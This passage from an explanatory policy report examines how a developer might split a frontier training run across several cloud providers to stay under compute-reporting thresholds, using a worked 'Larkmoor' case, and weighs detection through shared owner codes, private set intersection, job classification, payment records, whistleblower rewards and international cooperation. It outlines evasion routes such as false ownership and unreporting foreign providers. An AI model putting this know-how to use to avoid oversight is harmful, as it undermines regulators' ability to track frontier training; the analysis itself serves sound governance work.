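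Most developers that use several providers do so for ordinary reasons. Copenhagen Economics (2025), a consultancy, found that buyers often use several clouds or combine rented machines with their own. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, each rent from several cloud companies.

Large developers also train single models at more than one site. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples. The largest runs needed well over 100 megawatts in 2025, and a company may find it easier to get that much power across several data centres than at one. A scheme that treated every customer with several providers as a suspect would flag most leading developers.

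Splitting one run across unrelated providers used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange results constantly over very fast links. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer, often with about 500 times less communication. Kryś and colleagues think this could allow training over ordinary internet connections. Start-ups have already trained models with about 10 billion parameters on GPUs on different continents, though these models did worse on benchmarks than others of their size. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from a simulation that much larger runs of this kind look feasible, at extra cost.

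A provider therefore can't assume that a small cluster means a small project. But Kryś and colleagues stress that the new methods don't reduce the amount of computing a model needs. Providers still bill customers for the chip-hours, and the difficulty is adding them up across providers.

### Adding up the reports

Heim and colleagues expect that a provider can easily spot a run spread over its own data centres, because it can see all of them. When a run is spread over several companies, someone first has to work out which of their customers are the same.

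A common identifier would help most. Egan and Heim's identity check would already collect a tax number or similar code for each company. If every provider also reported the same code for the ultimate owner, the four Larkmoor reports would be grouped together. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) suggests using such codes instead of legal names, so that the reports reveal less. If even one provider accepted a convincing false owner, though, that account would be separated from the rest.

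If providers reported the rate of use as well as the total, officials could add up the rates on the first day of a rental. Larkmoor, at its combined rate, would take about 75 days to reach 10^26 operations, so officials would have time to ask about its plans. They would still need running totals to catch a customer that uses one provider after another. The authority would have to keep those totals for as long as a training run might last, which Seferis and Fist put at 18 months.

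The obvious choice to receive this information is a public body that every provider reports to. It would need to hear about customers well below the legal threshold. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* recommends monitoring such customers, partly to detect splitting. All four of Larkmoor's providers would have to report it if the reporting threshold were 10^25 operations, but none would at 10^26.

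The body would also need rules against double counting. When a specialist cloud rents chips to Microsoft and Microsoft rents them out again, both companies could report the same hours. The body could borrow from the November 2026 export rule, which adds up a customer's chips across linked data centres. Chips at unrelated providers with no shared network would presumably still count separately.

Egan and Heim suggest that providers could use a cryptographic technique called private set intersection to find shared customers without handing over their customer lists. In one common version, provider A scrambles its customers' codes with a secret key, and provider B scrambles the results again with its own key. They then do the same with B's list, with B going first. A customer on both lists ends up with the same doubly scrambled code, and the other customers' codes stay unreadable.

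A match alone is not very informative, because large developers usually have several providers. The companies would also have to add up the amounts and tell a regulator when the total passed the threshold. If provider D used Tarn's own code instead of its owner's, there would be no match.

### Testing Seferis and Fist's method

Seferis and Fist argue that splitting a project across providers is detectable if each provider can classify its own jobs. The provider measures a job's total operations, its rate and the speed of the connections between its servers. It classifies the job as training if all three measures exceed their limits, and as potential training if any one does. The limit on a single job's operations is much lower than the legal threshold, for example 10^24 instead of 10^26, so that pieces of a larger run still exceed it.

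A second program collects all of one customer's suspect jobs. It adds up jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the sum or the combined rate is too high, inspectors take a closer look.

Classifying jobs this way is much easier than telling training from inference, because a provider mostly has to notice that a job is large. It should therefore also catch large reinforcement-learning jobs, which look like inference on most of their chips. It also produces more false alarms, because running a busy chatbot is a large job too. Seferis and Fist accept the false alarms because they expect very few companies to be able to afford frontier training.

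Their own limit on the rate suggests that the list of suspects would be longer. They would set it so low that nobody below it could train a frontier model in less than three or four years. For a model that takes 10^26 operations, a three-year minimum puts the limit at about 1.06 × 10^18 operations a second, the peak speed of some 1,070 H100s. Larkmoor's original cluster of 4,096 H100s is nearly four times that size. Many companies with no frontier model must also have clusters above the limit, and inspectors would have to clear most of them with a few quick questions.

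Establishing customers' identity is harder than classifying their jobs. The program starts from one customer's jobs, so it would compare Larkmoor's jobs with Tarn's only if an ownership check had already linked the two customers.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the method would also fail if the parts of a run exchanged almost no data, but they think even a thousandfold cut in communication would leave a large and regular flow between frontier-scale jobs. Kryś and colleagues, however, expect that developers could disguise the pattern and that providers would struggle to detect it without sharing information. Neither paper tests its view on real jobs. A regulator could avoid the problem by adding up all of a customer's computing, whether or not the jobs communicate, but this would produce still more false alarms.

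Heim and colleagues hope that the threshold will discourage splitting. If a new model needs ten times as much computing as the threshold, its developer would have to find more than ten providers with very large clusters, and few such providers exist. This argument is good for the very largest runs but much weaker for a model only slightly above the threshold. Copenhagen Economics also counts over 100 providers of computing for generative AI, although most are probably too small to matter here.

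### Chip registers, payments and whistleblowers

Some evidence of a split project can be found outside the cloud companies' logs. Training across many sites wastes some computing, so it takes more chips. A register of chip owners would make it harder to gather those chips unnoticed. Rahman considers a register with location checks one of the best defences, though it would miss many chips already in use. It would name only the chips' owners, which in Larkmoor's case are the four providers. A register is therefore more useful against a developer that hides its own machines than against one that rents.

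Payments are better evidence against a renter. Larkmoor's four rentals come to about 84 million GPU-hours. Even at $1 per GPU-hour, one corporate group would have paid cloud companies $84 million in three months, and its accounts should show the payments. Rahman thinks investigators could easily detect private companies buying chips on a very large scale in a market economy. A government could hide its spending more easily.

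Rahman also favours rewards for whistleblowers, because a developer with machines at hundreds of sites needs many people to install and maintain them. When the developer rents, the cloud companies' staff do that work and may know nothing about the project, so a tip would probably have to come from the developer's own employees. The US securities regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties their tips lead to. In 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would offer similar rewards for reporting breaches of the chip export rules. Rahman wants a parallel programme for unauthorised training runs.

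### What competition law allows

Antitrust law limits what information rival cloud companies can share. If Amazon knew how many chips a customer rented from Google, it could use that figure when negotiating with the customer. Egan and Heim raised this obstacle in 2023 and asked the Commerce Department to work out guidance with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law.

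They took some hope from a 2014 statement by the two agencies that companies could generally share information about cyberattacks. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covered technical details such as attack signatures, not prices, output or customers. A list of who rents how many chips is customer information, so the statement offers cloud companies little protection.

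The agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. The Justice Department now says the withdrawal left industry without guidance. On 23 February 2026, the agencies began asking for comments on a replacement. The topics include information and data sharing, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). *The “Safety” Cartel*, by aicentral, notes that the agencies had not issued a replacement by the middle of the year.

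Since then the argument has mostly been about AI developers. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that they have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they can slow development together. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it could protect the leading companies from new rivals. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any lab with a concern.

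It is still unclear whether cloud companies may legally compare their customers. Reporting to a public body is probably the safest arrangement, because each provider would disclose only its own customers and learn nothing about its rivals'. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), American cloud companies had no binding duty in June 2026 to report this way, or even to verify their customers' identities. Congress could create that duty and, in the same law, protect any necessary exchange of information between providers. Guidance from the agencies would be quicker but, according to Mondaq, wouldn't stop private lawsuits.

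### When one provider is outside the scheme

If provider D were in a country that requires no reports, the other three would report a total of 9.2 × 10^25 operations, and Larkmoor would seem to be just under California's threshold.

If only a few countries had reporting rules, this could become common. Heim and colleagues warn that customers may move their work to less strict countries, and that some governments might encourage this, much as Ireland attracted companies with low taxes. If provider D were a foreign branch of an American company, US law might still reach its records, but local privacy law could forbid the branch from handing them over. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could instead report to the government of the customer's country, which would share agreed information with the US government.

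The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would do little about this. It would let the Commerce Department require cloud companies to verify that their customers are not under export restrictions (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A developer that isn't under those restrictions could pass the check at all four providers.

Banking regulators deal with such gaps through the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989. It sets common standards and publishes a list of countries that don't meet them, and banks elsewhere examine customers from those countries more closely. Heim and colleagues would like a similar body for computing. They also discuss selling advanced chips only to countries that join. That would be a strong incentive to join while the US and its allies control the best chips, but it could damage the American chip industry and give buyers a reason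 to look elsewhere.

A regulator could narrow the gap without the other country's help. It could require Larkmoor to list all its providers, including foreign ones, and check the list against Larkmoor's payments. It could also use chip sellers' records to estimate how many H100s provider D owned, and therefore the most that provider could have added to the total. If Larkmoor were also based outside the scheme, it would have no duty to answer, and the regulator would have only the sales records and whatever intelligence agencies could find out.
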